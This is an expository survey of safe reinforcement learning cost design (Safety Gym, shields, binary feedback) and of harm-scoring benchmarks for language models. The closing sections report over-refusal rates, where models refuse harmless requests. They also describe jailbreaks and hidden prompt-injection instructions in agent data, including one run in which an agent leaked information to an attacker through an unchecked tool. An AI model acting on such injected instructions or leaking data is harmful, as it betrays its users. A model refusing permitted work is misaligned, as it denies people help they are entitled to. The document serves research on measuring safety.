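Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released with their proposal, is a set of simulated rooms in which a robot must reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The robot can be Point, which slides on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. It should avoid dangerous patches of floor called hazards, fragile vases, pillars, the wrong buttons, and small moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels of difficulty. The lowest level contains nothing unsafe, so the other two provide the 18 environments for safety research.

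The default cost is an indicator, and all 18 environments use it, although users can change the cost functions and the simulator reports a separate cost for each kind of object. For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues also combined these costs into one signal, which equals 1 if the robot did anything unsafe in that step. A robot that stands in a hazard while knocking over a vase incurs the same cost as one that only brushes against the vase.

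What counts as unsafe also depends on how the task is configured. Level 1 of the goal task includes a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, but at level 2 hitting a vase incurs a cost of 1.

The limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, or 2.5%. Ray and colleagues compared two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that add a Lagrange multiplier. They also included CPO (constrained policy optimization), which calculates a new penalty at each update instead of adjusting the previous one. The table shows averages over the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy exceeds the limit, and "cost rate" is the share of unsafe steps over all of training.

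| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed more than 97% of the excess cost but lost about three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also most of the excess cost, which contradicted an earlier comparison in which it had done better than Lagrangian methods. The lost return partly reflects a failure to learn, rather than an unavoidable tradeoff with safety. The Doggo robot learned to walk well in unconstrained training but earned essentially no return with PPO-Lagrangian, so the algorithm had failed to learn safe walking at all. These early results come from three training runs per environment, with settings tuned by hand.

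A figure of 0.026 describes how often the robots did something unsafe. It would be the same if each contact had been ten times as violent, so distinguishing those cases requires a measure of severity. There is still a reasonable case for counting. Ray and colleagues favour the cost rate because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, which is true only when each unsafe step adds the same amount. A limit of 25 unsafe steps is also easy to understand and check, whereas a severity-weighted limit on floor hazards, broken vases and collisions with gremlins would require the benchmark's designers to decide how severe each is relative to the others.

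### What later benchmarks use

Safety Gym's main successor is Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium. It adds robots, tasks with several agents and tasks that rely on camera images, but it keeps the indicator cost and the limit of 25. Its documentation describes a switch, on by default, that makes every cost either 1 or 0 at each step. A user who wants graded costs has to turn it off.

The new tasks mostly follow the same pattern. In one, a robot hand throws a ball while keeping a finger joint within 10 degrees of its central position, and each step outside that range costs 1. A harder version restricts three joints, and the cost is still 1 whether one joint is out of range or all three are. In another group of tasks, robots get more reward for running faster but must respect a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on these tasks was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. The robots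 exceeded the limit far less often, but a step at 1% over the limit has the same cost as a step at double the limit.

The literature is inconsistent about what the cost is in these speed tasks. Ji and colleagues describe it in their main text as the robot's speed, and in an appendix as an indicator that equals 1 when the speed exceeds the limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the speed itself as the cost for its running robots, although it uses indicators for leaving a safe region and for hitting obstacles. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) takes its speed limits from Safety-Gymnasium and states that the cost is binary, with a limit of 25 on the total cost per episode. The difference matters because under the indicator, a total of 25 means 25 steps over the speed limit. If the cost is the speed, a robot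 moving at a speed of 1 reaches that total after 25 steps, even if it never exceeds the speed limit.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses both binary and graded costs. It runs its simulations on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster. It assigns binary costs to going too fast, leaving the permitted area, colliding with a solid obstacle and touching the ground with the wrong leg. The cost of entering a hazard region can grow with how far in the robot goes, and the cost of rising above a permitted height grows with the excess. None of the seven safe methods tested was best across all tasks.

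Tomilin and colleagues nevertheless apply the same threshold to every task, calling a policy safe if its total cost stays below 25. This threshold was originally a count of unsafe steps, and it still is on the tasks with binary costs. On the height task, however, the total is a sum of excess heights, so many slight violations can add up to the same cost as a few large ones.

Some researchers have instead made the limit stricter. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests its method on Safety-Gymnasium but sets the limit to 0 for all the algorithms it compares, because it aims for a policy that is safe with probability 1. At a limit of zero, the same policies are acceptable whether costs are binary or graded, because if costs can't be negative, an expected total of zero means that no step ever incurs any cost. The size of the cost still affects what the agent learns from its failures, and it allows a comparison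 between two policies that both fail.

Later calculations can also turn graded costs into binary ones. *Cost Functions*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, defines a cost as any number and notes that binary costs are common but not required. A positive cost can express a degree of violation or risk. However, the library's tools for calculating the probability of a violation treat any cost above 0.5 as a violation by convention. These tools treat a cost of 0.51 the same as a cost of 1, so the designer's grading affects the calculated probability only by determining which costs exceed 0.5.

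### Learning from yes-or-no feedback

In a simulator, designers can choose between a binary and a graded cost, because the program computes the robot's exact speed and how deep it has gone into a hazard. A human judge often can't give such numbers. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that most methods for guaranteeing safety at every step nevertheless assume numerical feedback. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, learns from binary labels, "safe" or "unsafe".

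It aims to ensure that, with high probability, every step from now until the end of the run is safe. Checking only the next action is not enough, because a safe action can lead to a state where no safe action is left, which is why Hans and colleagues needed their supercritical states. For example, if a car is doing 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, no driver can avoid a crash. The agent also doesn't know in advance how its actions affect the world, and those effects are partly random.

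No algorithm could do this if the labels followed no pattern, so LoBiSaRL assumes one. Each combination of state and action has a hidden score f, which is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to the wall. A typical choice for the link between score and label is the logistic function:

P("safe") = eᶠ / (1 + eᶠ)

An action with a score of 0 is then labelled "safe" half the time, and one with a score of 3 about 95% of the time. The agent doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from the labels it has received. It uses the estimate and the uncertainty in that estimate to calculate a lower bound on the score of any action it is considering.

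With few labels, that bound is too loose to be useful. LoBiSaRL therefore also uses a cautious policy that the designer supplies, such as driving at a low constant speed. Under this policy, the state changes only slightly between steps. The algorithm assumes that similar situations have similar features, so a small change in the state can lower the score only slightly. Departing from the cautious policy allows larger changes and hence larger drops. These limits on how far the score can drop give a second lower bound, and the agent uses the higher of the two.

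Before each action, the agent takes the lower bound on the current score and subtracts the most that the score could fall by the end of the run. If the result is below a threshold, it rejects the action and takes the nearest one that passes. The possible fall has three parts:

- drift that can happen even under the cautious policy
- the effect of departing from that policy now
- the effect of departing from it later

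The check leaves out the effect of later departures from the cautious policy, since the agent can always return to that policy after this step. A Lagrange multiplier controls how far the agent departs from it in search of reward.

The experimenters tested LoBiSaRL on 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 squares, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety, which took 26.8 unsafe actions on average. An agent that checked only whether its next action was safe, without looking further ahead as LoBiSaRL does, earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions. The result is little evidence of how LoBiSaRL would do with human judges, because the experimenters generated the labels from the same type of model that the algorithm assumes, and real judgments may not fit it.

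Judges can also label whole trajectories instead of individual steps. Low and Kumar (2025) observe in *TraCeS* that writing a cost function requires someone to anticipate every possible unsafe behaviour. Their method instead trains a model on trajectory labels to estimate how much each step contributed to the verdict. On the server, a reviewer might mark a week of the agent's activity as unsafe, and the model would have to identify Tuesday's deletion as the cause by comparing that week with others. This saves the reviewer a lot of work, but the model needs enough varied trajectories to separate the deletion from everything else that happened that week.

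LoBiSaRL's hidden score can take any value, but it reflects how likely the label is to be "safe", not how bad an unsafe action would be. These methods therefore do not recover a graded cost from binary labels. If every reviewer rejected both moving the production table, at a loss of 1, and stopping the payment service, at a loss of 40, the two actions would get equally low scores, and no number of further yes-or-no labels would separate them.

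## Shields that block actions leading to forbidden states

Most algorithms commonly used for constrained reinforcement learning have to break a rule many times before they learn to follow it. A shield is a separate component that checks each action and blocks any that could lead to a forbidden state, so the agent can follow the rule while it learns. The Blocker in the Atari experiments was a learned shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead compute the shield from a written rule and a model of the environment, so they can prove that it works.

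### From a rule to a shield

Their main example is a hot water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and should learn to keep the heating bill low, although nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. The engineers do know that the tank holds 100 litres, that up to 1 litre per second flows out, and that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Building the shield takes six steps:

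1. Write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) says that the tank never overflows. The method accepts only safety rules, which are rules whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. "Never overflow" is one, but "fill the tank eventually" is not, because there is always more time to comply.
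2. Translate the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the events one by one and moves to an error state as soon as they break the rule. Here its states record how recently the valve switched.
3. Write a coarse model of the environment, called an abstraction. It needs to cover only what matters for the rule, such as how fast the water level can change. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can.
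4. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game. At each step the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent then picks an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches the error state. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.
5. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with every state except the error state. It removes each state in which the environment can leave the agent without an action that stays inside the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
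6. Allow exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region.

The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100. Below 4 litres the shield keeps the valve open, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

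The valve rule concerns a sequence of events, so it cannot be written as a set of forbidden water levels. The automaton adds the recent history to the state, which allows the rule to be written as a set of forbidden states again. Adding the remaining safety budget to the state did the same for the robot in the hazardous region.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace the action it chooses if that action is unsafe. Replacement works even for an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer can punish it for the blocked action or give that action the reward its replacement earned. Either way, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

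Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. Both results depend on the abstraction being accurate. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres may flood the tank. If the engineers assume 3 litres to be careful when the true maximum is 2, the shield also blocks harmless openings between 90 and 93 litres.

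### The car and the cliff

An agent can plan ahead even when states have only binary labels. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The only forbidden states are those in which the car has gone over the edge, but the shield has to slow it down long before then.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the car can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, and then moves that many metres. From a speed of 4, full braking takes it another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres. The calculation of the winning region finds this distance by working backwards:

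- With 2 metres or less to the edge, even full braking sends the car over at once, so the first round removes these states.
- With 3 or 4 metres, full braking leads to a state that the first round removed, so the second round removes these too.
- With 5 metres, the car goes over one second later still, and the third round removes this state.
- With 6 metres, the car can stop exactly at the edge, so this state remains.

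At 9 metres the shield already forces the car to brake, because holding the speed at 4 would leave only 5 metres. The label is still 0 everywhere on the road, so the shield relies entirely on the model to predict which actions lead to a forbidden state.

States outside the winning region correspond to what Hans and colleagues call supercritical states. A shield with a good enough model can therefore prevent the kind of early mistake that the Atari experiments left out.

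### Learning which states are doomed

Without a model, an agent would have to learn from experience which states are doomed. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study this problem in environments without randomness, where action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. Let i(s) be the indicator of the forbidden set, and let b(s, a) equal 1 if the agent cannot avoid failure after taking action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Then

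b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min b(s′, a′)

where the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In words, an action is unsafe if the current state is forbidden or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

A learner can start with a guess for b and repeatedly replace the left-hand side with the right-hand side, an update called the binary Bellman operator. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor, each update brings any two guesses closer together, so all guesses converge to the same answer. The binary version has no discount factor, so two guesses can remain different forever. For a parked car whose only action is to stay parked, the equation reduces to b = b, which is true for both 0 and 1. If the learner mislabels the parked car as doomed, further updates won't correct the mistake. Labeling every state unsafe also satisfies the equation in every environment.

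Castellano and colleagues prove that in every other solution, an agent that starts in a state labelled safe can remain among such states forever. Wrong solutions can therefore err only by labelling safe states unsafe. They can mislabel a whole region this way if the agent cannot get from there to the states labelled safe. For example, if one car park is labelled safe, a second can be labelled unsafe when no road leads from it to the first.

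The usual remedy is to add a discount factor, which leaves only one solution but also gives distant failures small values. With a factor of 0.9, the parked car correctly gets a value of 0, but an unavoidable crash 50 steps away gets 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Someone then has to choose a threshold strict enough to catch such crashes, and a strict threshold also rules out many safe actions.

Castellano and colleagues instead keep the equation without a discount and add examples known to be safe. They retrain a neural network until its labels are consistent across all the data. In their test, the agent had to keep a pendulum from falling past the horizontal, and the safe examples were states close to upright balance. The agent failed less often during training than one using a well-known discounted method, and it almost never failed after training. The discounted method was equally safe only with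 a strict threshold, which left fewer actions to explore. The proof requires labels to be consistent in every state, but the algorithm can check only the transitions it has collected.

### Margins around the forbidden set

Control engineers often put a graded margin around a binary set. Reachability analysis replaces the indicator with a signed distance h(s), which is positive outside the forbidden set and negative inside it. The analysis then computes the largest margin that the agent can maintain from now on. For the car at a speed of 4, that margin is 3 metres when the cliff is 9 metres away and −1 metre when it is 5 metres away.

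A control barrier function limits how quickly the agent may use up its margin. A typical condition is h(s′) ≥ 0.8 h(s), under which a margin of 10 can shrink to 8 and then to 6.4 but never becomes negative. The function must account for speed as well as distance, or the car may reach a state where no action meets the condition.

These margins give a stronger warning as the boundary gets closer, but they don't measure how bad crossing it would be. A car that can stop 3 metres short of a hedge has the same margin as one that can stop 3 metres short of a cliff.

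### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield, like the one for the water tank, blocks an action even if the bad outcome is very unlikely. If the server's forbidden set includes the state in which an audit finds the logs missing, and the model includes audits, the shield blocks the deletion even though the chance of such an audit is only 10%. This corrects the failure of the label that covered only one step ahead. But if every action carries some risk, as in driving, the winning region is empty.

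Probabilistic shields therefore allow actions whose risk is small enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library for building them. The library calculates an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. With a threshold of 0.1, such a shield allows the agent to delete the logs, because the risk is exactly 0.1. If the list of forbidden states also includes having moved the production table, the shield blocks the move, because it is certain to lead to a forbidden state. The expected loss is 6 for the deletion and only 1 for the move, but the threshold applies only to probability.

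The calculation can also miss a forbidden state that is on the list. In Pranger and Könighofer's sample code, it covers only the next 15 steps, so an audit on the sixteenth would not count.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces its threshold. This holds for each action by itself but not for a whole run, because the agent does not have to behave as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent deletes logs on ten nights, each deletion has a separate 10% chance of causing a failed audit, and the outcome is known by the next evening. The chance of at least one failed audit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though every deletion passes the shield's test.

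### Why no shield can do everything

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask whether a shield can limit the risk of the whole run without getting in the way of safe agents. Such a shield would have to do two things:

- keep the total risk within the threshold, whatever policy the agent follows
- never change the behaviour of a policy whose total risk is already within the threshold

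A classical shield does both when the threshold is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

The proof uses a small example with a threshold of 0.5. From its starting state, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In either state it can take a careful action, which avoids the bad state, or a reckless one, which is certain to reach it.

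| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

Suppose some shield meets both requirements. If the agent reaches s₁ and proposes the reckless action, it may be following a policy that would have been careful in s₂. That policy is within the threshold, so the shield must allow the action. By the same reasoning, it must allow the reckless action in s₂. But then the shield also allows a policy that is reckless in both states to run unchanged, with a total risk of 1, which contradicts the first requirement. For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues add a random step before this example, with probabilities chosen so that the same argument applies.

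Each run passes through only one of the two states, so the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. Moldovan and Abbeel's conclusion that safety is a property of policies applies here too. With a threshold of zero, the shield doesn't need that information, because a reckless action in either state is enough to break the limit. A shield can therefore enforce "never" one action at a time, which is an advantage of that rule.

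### Three compromises

Heck and colleagues propose three kinds of shield that each meet part of the goal.

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever this run did not go. In the example, it allows the reckless action in s₁ because the total risk would be 0.5 if the agent were careful in s₂, and it allows the reckless action in s₂ by assuming the agent would be careful in s₁. The shield never interferes with a policy whose total risk is within the threshold, but it can let the total risk reach 1. Over a longer run, it keeps a tally of the extra risk, adding at each step the probability of getting that far multiplied by the amount the chosen action adds to the lowest achievable risk. If an action would push the tally over the limit, the shield replaces it with the safest action.

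A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in all other states. Under that assumption, a reckless action in either s₁ or s₂ would bring the total risk to 1, so the shield blocks both. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the example the agent can take none of the risk that the designer was willing to accept.

A saturated shield fixes in advance how the permitted risk is divided. It might allow the reckless action only in s₁, or allow it with a probability of up to 0.3 in s₁ and up to 0.7 in s₂. The total risk never exceeds 0.5, and the shield could not allow any more policies without breaking that limit. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one.

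They approximate one from a log of the agent's past choices. Starting from a classical shield, they add the choices one at a time and keep each addition only if every policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. If the reckless action in s₁ comes first, it uses up all the permitted risk, and the shield will block the reckless action in s₂ even if taking it there would be more useful. A version that learns while the agent operates can add new choices only between runs. If it added them immediately, it would allow the reckless action in whichever state the agent reached, and the total risk could again be 1.

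The table shows how these shields performed with an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The shield in the fourth column limits how much any single action may raise the risk.

| Task and risk limit | No shield | Classical | Limit per action | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
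| Slippery corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Drone delivery, small map, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Drone delivery, large map, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

The shield built from a log gave the agent more freedom than the classical shield in all four cases, and the resulting risk was almost exactly the permitted amount. In three cases, the shield with a limit per action blocked either nothing or as much as the classical shield. In the fourth, it was both safer and more permissive than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed that in advance. The pessimistic shield was too restrictive in these tests, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the shield with a limit per action.

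The logs contained a million steps, although in most cases 40,000 gave nearly all of the gain. The logs helped less when the agent's behaviour was hard to predict. For example, for an agent that chose at random on the small drone map, the shield built from a log allowed 72% of choices, the same as the classical shield.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the probability of every transition. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead use samples to calculate, for each transition, an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals.

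Suppose the risk that a deletion leads to a failed audit is unknown, and none of 20 sampled deletions has led to one. A 95% confidence interval for the risk would reach 17%, so a robust shield with a 10% limit would block the deletion. After 36 samples without a failed audit, the upper end would fall just below 10%, and the shield would allow the deletion. In practice the intervals have to be wider, because all of them must be correct at once.

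The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, every policy the robust shield admits is safe and every safe policy is admissible. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the agent here has to reveal more about its plans. It has a budget of permitted risk, and before each step it must declare what its budget would be in each possible next state. The average of these budgets under the worst-case probabilities must not exceed the current budget. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the agent can claim a budget of 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, or the reverse, but not 1 in both. The shield therefore has the information about the other branch that it lacked in the impossibility proof.

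In tests on three kinds of simulated task, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the limit when there were few samples. Robust shields stayed within it, and the agent's reward approached what it could earn with a known model as the number of samples grew. But a robust shield could not be built from too few samples, and the experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The designer also has to know either which transitions are possible or how small their probabilities can be, since no number of samples can prove that an event never happens.

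Other methods do not need a model of the transitions. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also gives the agent a budget, in this case for expected cost. In the paper's example, the limit is 0.5 and the best policy takes a costly action half the time, whereas a classical shield would always block that action. The *PROSH* shield relies on a learned estimate of the lowest cost the agent can still achieve, so errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

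*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies a shield to options, which are longer pieces of behaviour such as driving to the next junction. A hand-written program gives the probability that each step is safe, and a neural network learns the probability that a whole option will be safe. Every option ends within a fixed number of steps, so the equation for this probability has only one solution, which avoids the problem of the parked car.

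This shield makes unsafe options less likely but does not necessarily block them. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the probability that the option is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, an agent might take a risky route 80% of the time and a completely safe one 20% of the time without the shield. If the risky route has a 50% chance of being safe, the agent will take it 67% of the time with the shield. In a simulated town where a car sometimes repeated its previous move by accident, the shield still led to 75% fewer violations than one that looked one step ahead. The reduction was 98% when the network had learned from earlier data.

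All of these methods take the set of forbidden states as given. Pranger and Könighofer's library needs a model in which someone has already labelled the unsafe states, and robust shielding starts from a known safety rule. The program that Ascari and colleagues use lists two dangers, pedestrians and a military zone, and treats stopping as always safe.

If nobody has listed "an audit finds the logs missing" as a forbidden state, deleting the server's logs leads to no forbidden state and has a calculated risk of zero, so the classical shield and the shield with a threshold of 0.1 both allow it. More data on how often auditors ask for old logs would not change this, because it would affect only the probability of a state that is not on the forbidden list.

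## Pass or fail scoring of harm in language models

Safety tests for language models label each response as harmful or not harmful without a complete list of harmful texts to check against. Nobody could write such a list, although an engineer can list the states in which a water tank overflows. Instead, testers send the model a fixed set of requests, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each response. The testers then report the share labeled harmful.

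### Counting harmful responses

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, gave this design a standard form. Their benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, such as harassing someone or helping with a cybercrime, that most reasonable people would not want a public model to show. For each behaviour y, testers send the model N inputs that try to elicit it. A classifier c, which is itself a language model trained for this task, reads each response and returns 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is

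[ c(response 1, y) + … + c(response N, y) ] / N

This is an indicator cost averaged over responses, so a cruel message and practical help with a chemical weapon each add 1.

The classifier counts attempts, so if someone asks for malicious software and the model writes it, the response scores 1 even if the code doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to cause harm from its ability to do so. They made an exception for copyrighted material, where a response scores 1 only if it contains the text. On those tasks the largest models scored 1 more often, perhaps because smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

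HarmBench was designed mainly to make results comparable. Earlier work had used at least nine different test set-ups, and letting a model write longer or shorter responses could change its measured attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed the response length and applied the same procedure to 18 methods of eliciting harm and 33 models.

### Grading how useful a response is

Many earlier tests counted any response that wasn't a refusal as harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that such responses are often vague or incoherent and give a malicious user nothing. (A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safeguards.) In their benchmark, a judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

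(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A response with a 3 for specificity and a 5 for persuasiveness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

To test the formula, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses and compared the median ratings with the output of several automated graders. The last column of the table shows how well each grader reproduced the human ranking of jailbreaks, where 1 is a perfect match.

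| Grader | Output | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0 or 1 | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0 or 1 | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, with rubric | 0 to 1 | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | 0 to 1 | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

The binary HarmBench classifier was nearly as accurate as the graded scores, so most of the improvement over the phrase search came from a better definition of harm rather than from finer grading. Finer grading helped most on responses that people had rated above zero, where the average error was 0.196 with the rubric and 0.239 with HarmBench.

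Agents that use tools need a different rubric, because the harm lies in a sequence of actions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, expanded to 440 with variations, and each has a list of mostly mechanical checks. In a task about ordering a forged passport, a program checks whether the agent used all the necessary tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that passes only some checks gets partial credit. A separate judge records whether the agent refused.

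The two measures can rank models in opposite orders:

| Model | Tasks refused | Harm score | Harm score on tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro refused slightly more often than its predecessor, yet its harm score was twice as high because it was much better at the tasks it accepted. The harm score is the better guide to what a malicious user could do with the model today. But a low score that comes from incompetence will rise when the model is next upgraded, which is a good reason to record willingness separately, as HarmBench does.

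The refusal label also hides what the agent did before refusing. *AgentHarm* applies its judge to every message in the run, and *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, counts a task as refused if the agent refuses at any point. A task is therefore counted as refused even if the agent sends three threatening messages before declining to send a fourth.

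Both graded scores measure how fully the model did what the user asked, not how severe the harm would be, so full help with a petty fraud scores the same as full help with a terrorist attack.

### How tests in 2025 and 2026 score harm

Developers still mostly report pass rates. The main metric in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* is "not_unsafe", which a response passes if it contains nothing that the relevant policy forbids. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Anthropic's newer tests on election integrity also count borderline responses.

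Researchers more often grade responses on a scale and then reduce the grade to a pass or fail label. The judge in *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for auditing agents that work through a command line, records whether the agent refused and scores from 0 to 100 how much the response would help the user cause harm. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) scores responses from 1 to 5 and counts 3 or more as harmful. It then repeats the calculation with a cut-off of 4, which counts only explicitly prohibited content as harmful, so readers can see how much the result depends on the cut-off.

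The choice of grader also affects how accurately responses are classified. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) applied six graders to the same human-labelled responses from two datasets. Four graders return a yes or no, and two return a score, which Mu converted to a yes or no using a published threshold. The two that return scores agreed with the human labels most often on both datasets. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first dataset, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. Scoring responses by degree can therefore improve even a yes-or-no verdict. However, the same researchers built JADES and the first dataset, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success.

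JailbreakBench, a grader that gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the second dataset, but more than a third of the responses it flagged as harmful were not. Its overall accuracy was still high because only 73 of the 330 responses were harmful.

For agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) does grade the harm itself, on a seven-level scale from no harmful effect to a chain of increasingly harmful actions. The level depends on whether someone can undo the action, whether it affects other people and whether it gives anyone new access. The test uses simulated office tasks in which an attacker has hidden instructions in the data that the agent reads.

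With one defence, the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs at the two worst levels rose from one to three out of 50. Three runs are too few to show that the defence made severe harm more likely, but someone who saw only the pass rate would have had no reason to check. Another defence reduced the success rate to zero, although in one run the agent passed information to the attacker through a tool that the benchmark's check didn't cover.

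The scale's order is also questionable. Any completed attack that affects another person ranks as more severe than permanent harm to the user alone, so sending an outsider an unwanted calendar invitation counts as worse than losing the user's files.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

An administrator with a full disk and an intruder who wants to hide a break-in might both ask a chatbot how to delete a server's logs. The text of the response is the same in both cases, so no label based on the text alone can be right for both. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives a similar example. Someone who asks how much energy is needed to ignite a firework display could be planning a celebration or building a bomb.

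Mazeika and colleagues avoided the problem in HarmBench by removing or changing any behaviour that many people might want for legitimate reasons. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a model can do well on the benchmark and still handle ambiguous requests badly.

Developers can't leave those requests out of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier models learned to answer a request fully if they judged it safe and refuse it if they judged it unsafe. If 98 of every 100 people who ask about logs are administrators and the other two are intruders, a model that refuses the request turns away 98 harmless users, while a model that answers it gives two intruders full instructions. The model also generalises from its training labels, so it may refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Models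 also answer some requests they should refuse. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question about fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two released models refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8% of 250 safe prompts from a test called XSTest and 29% of 1,319 borderline prompts from OR-Bench-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B refused 8% and 18%. These rates reflect all of the models' training, not only the binary label.

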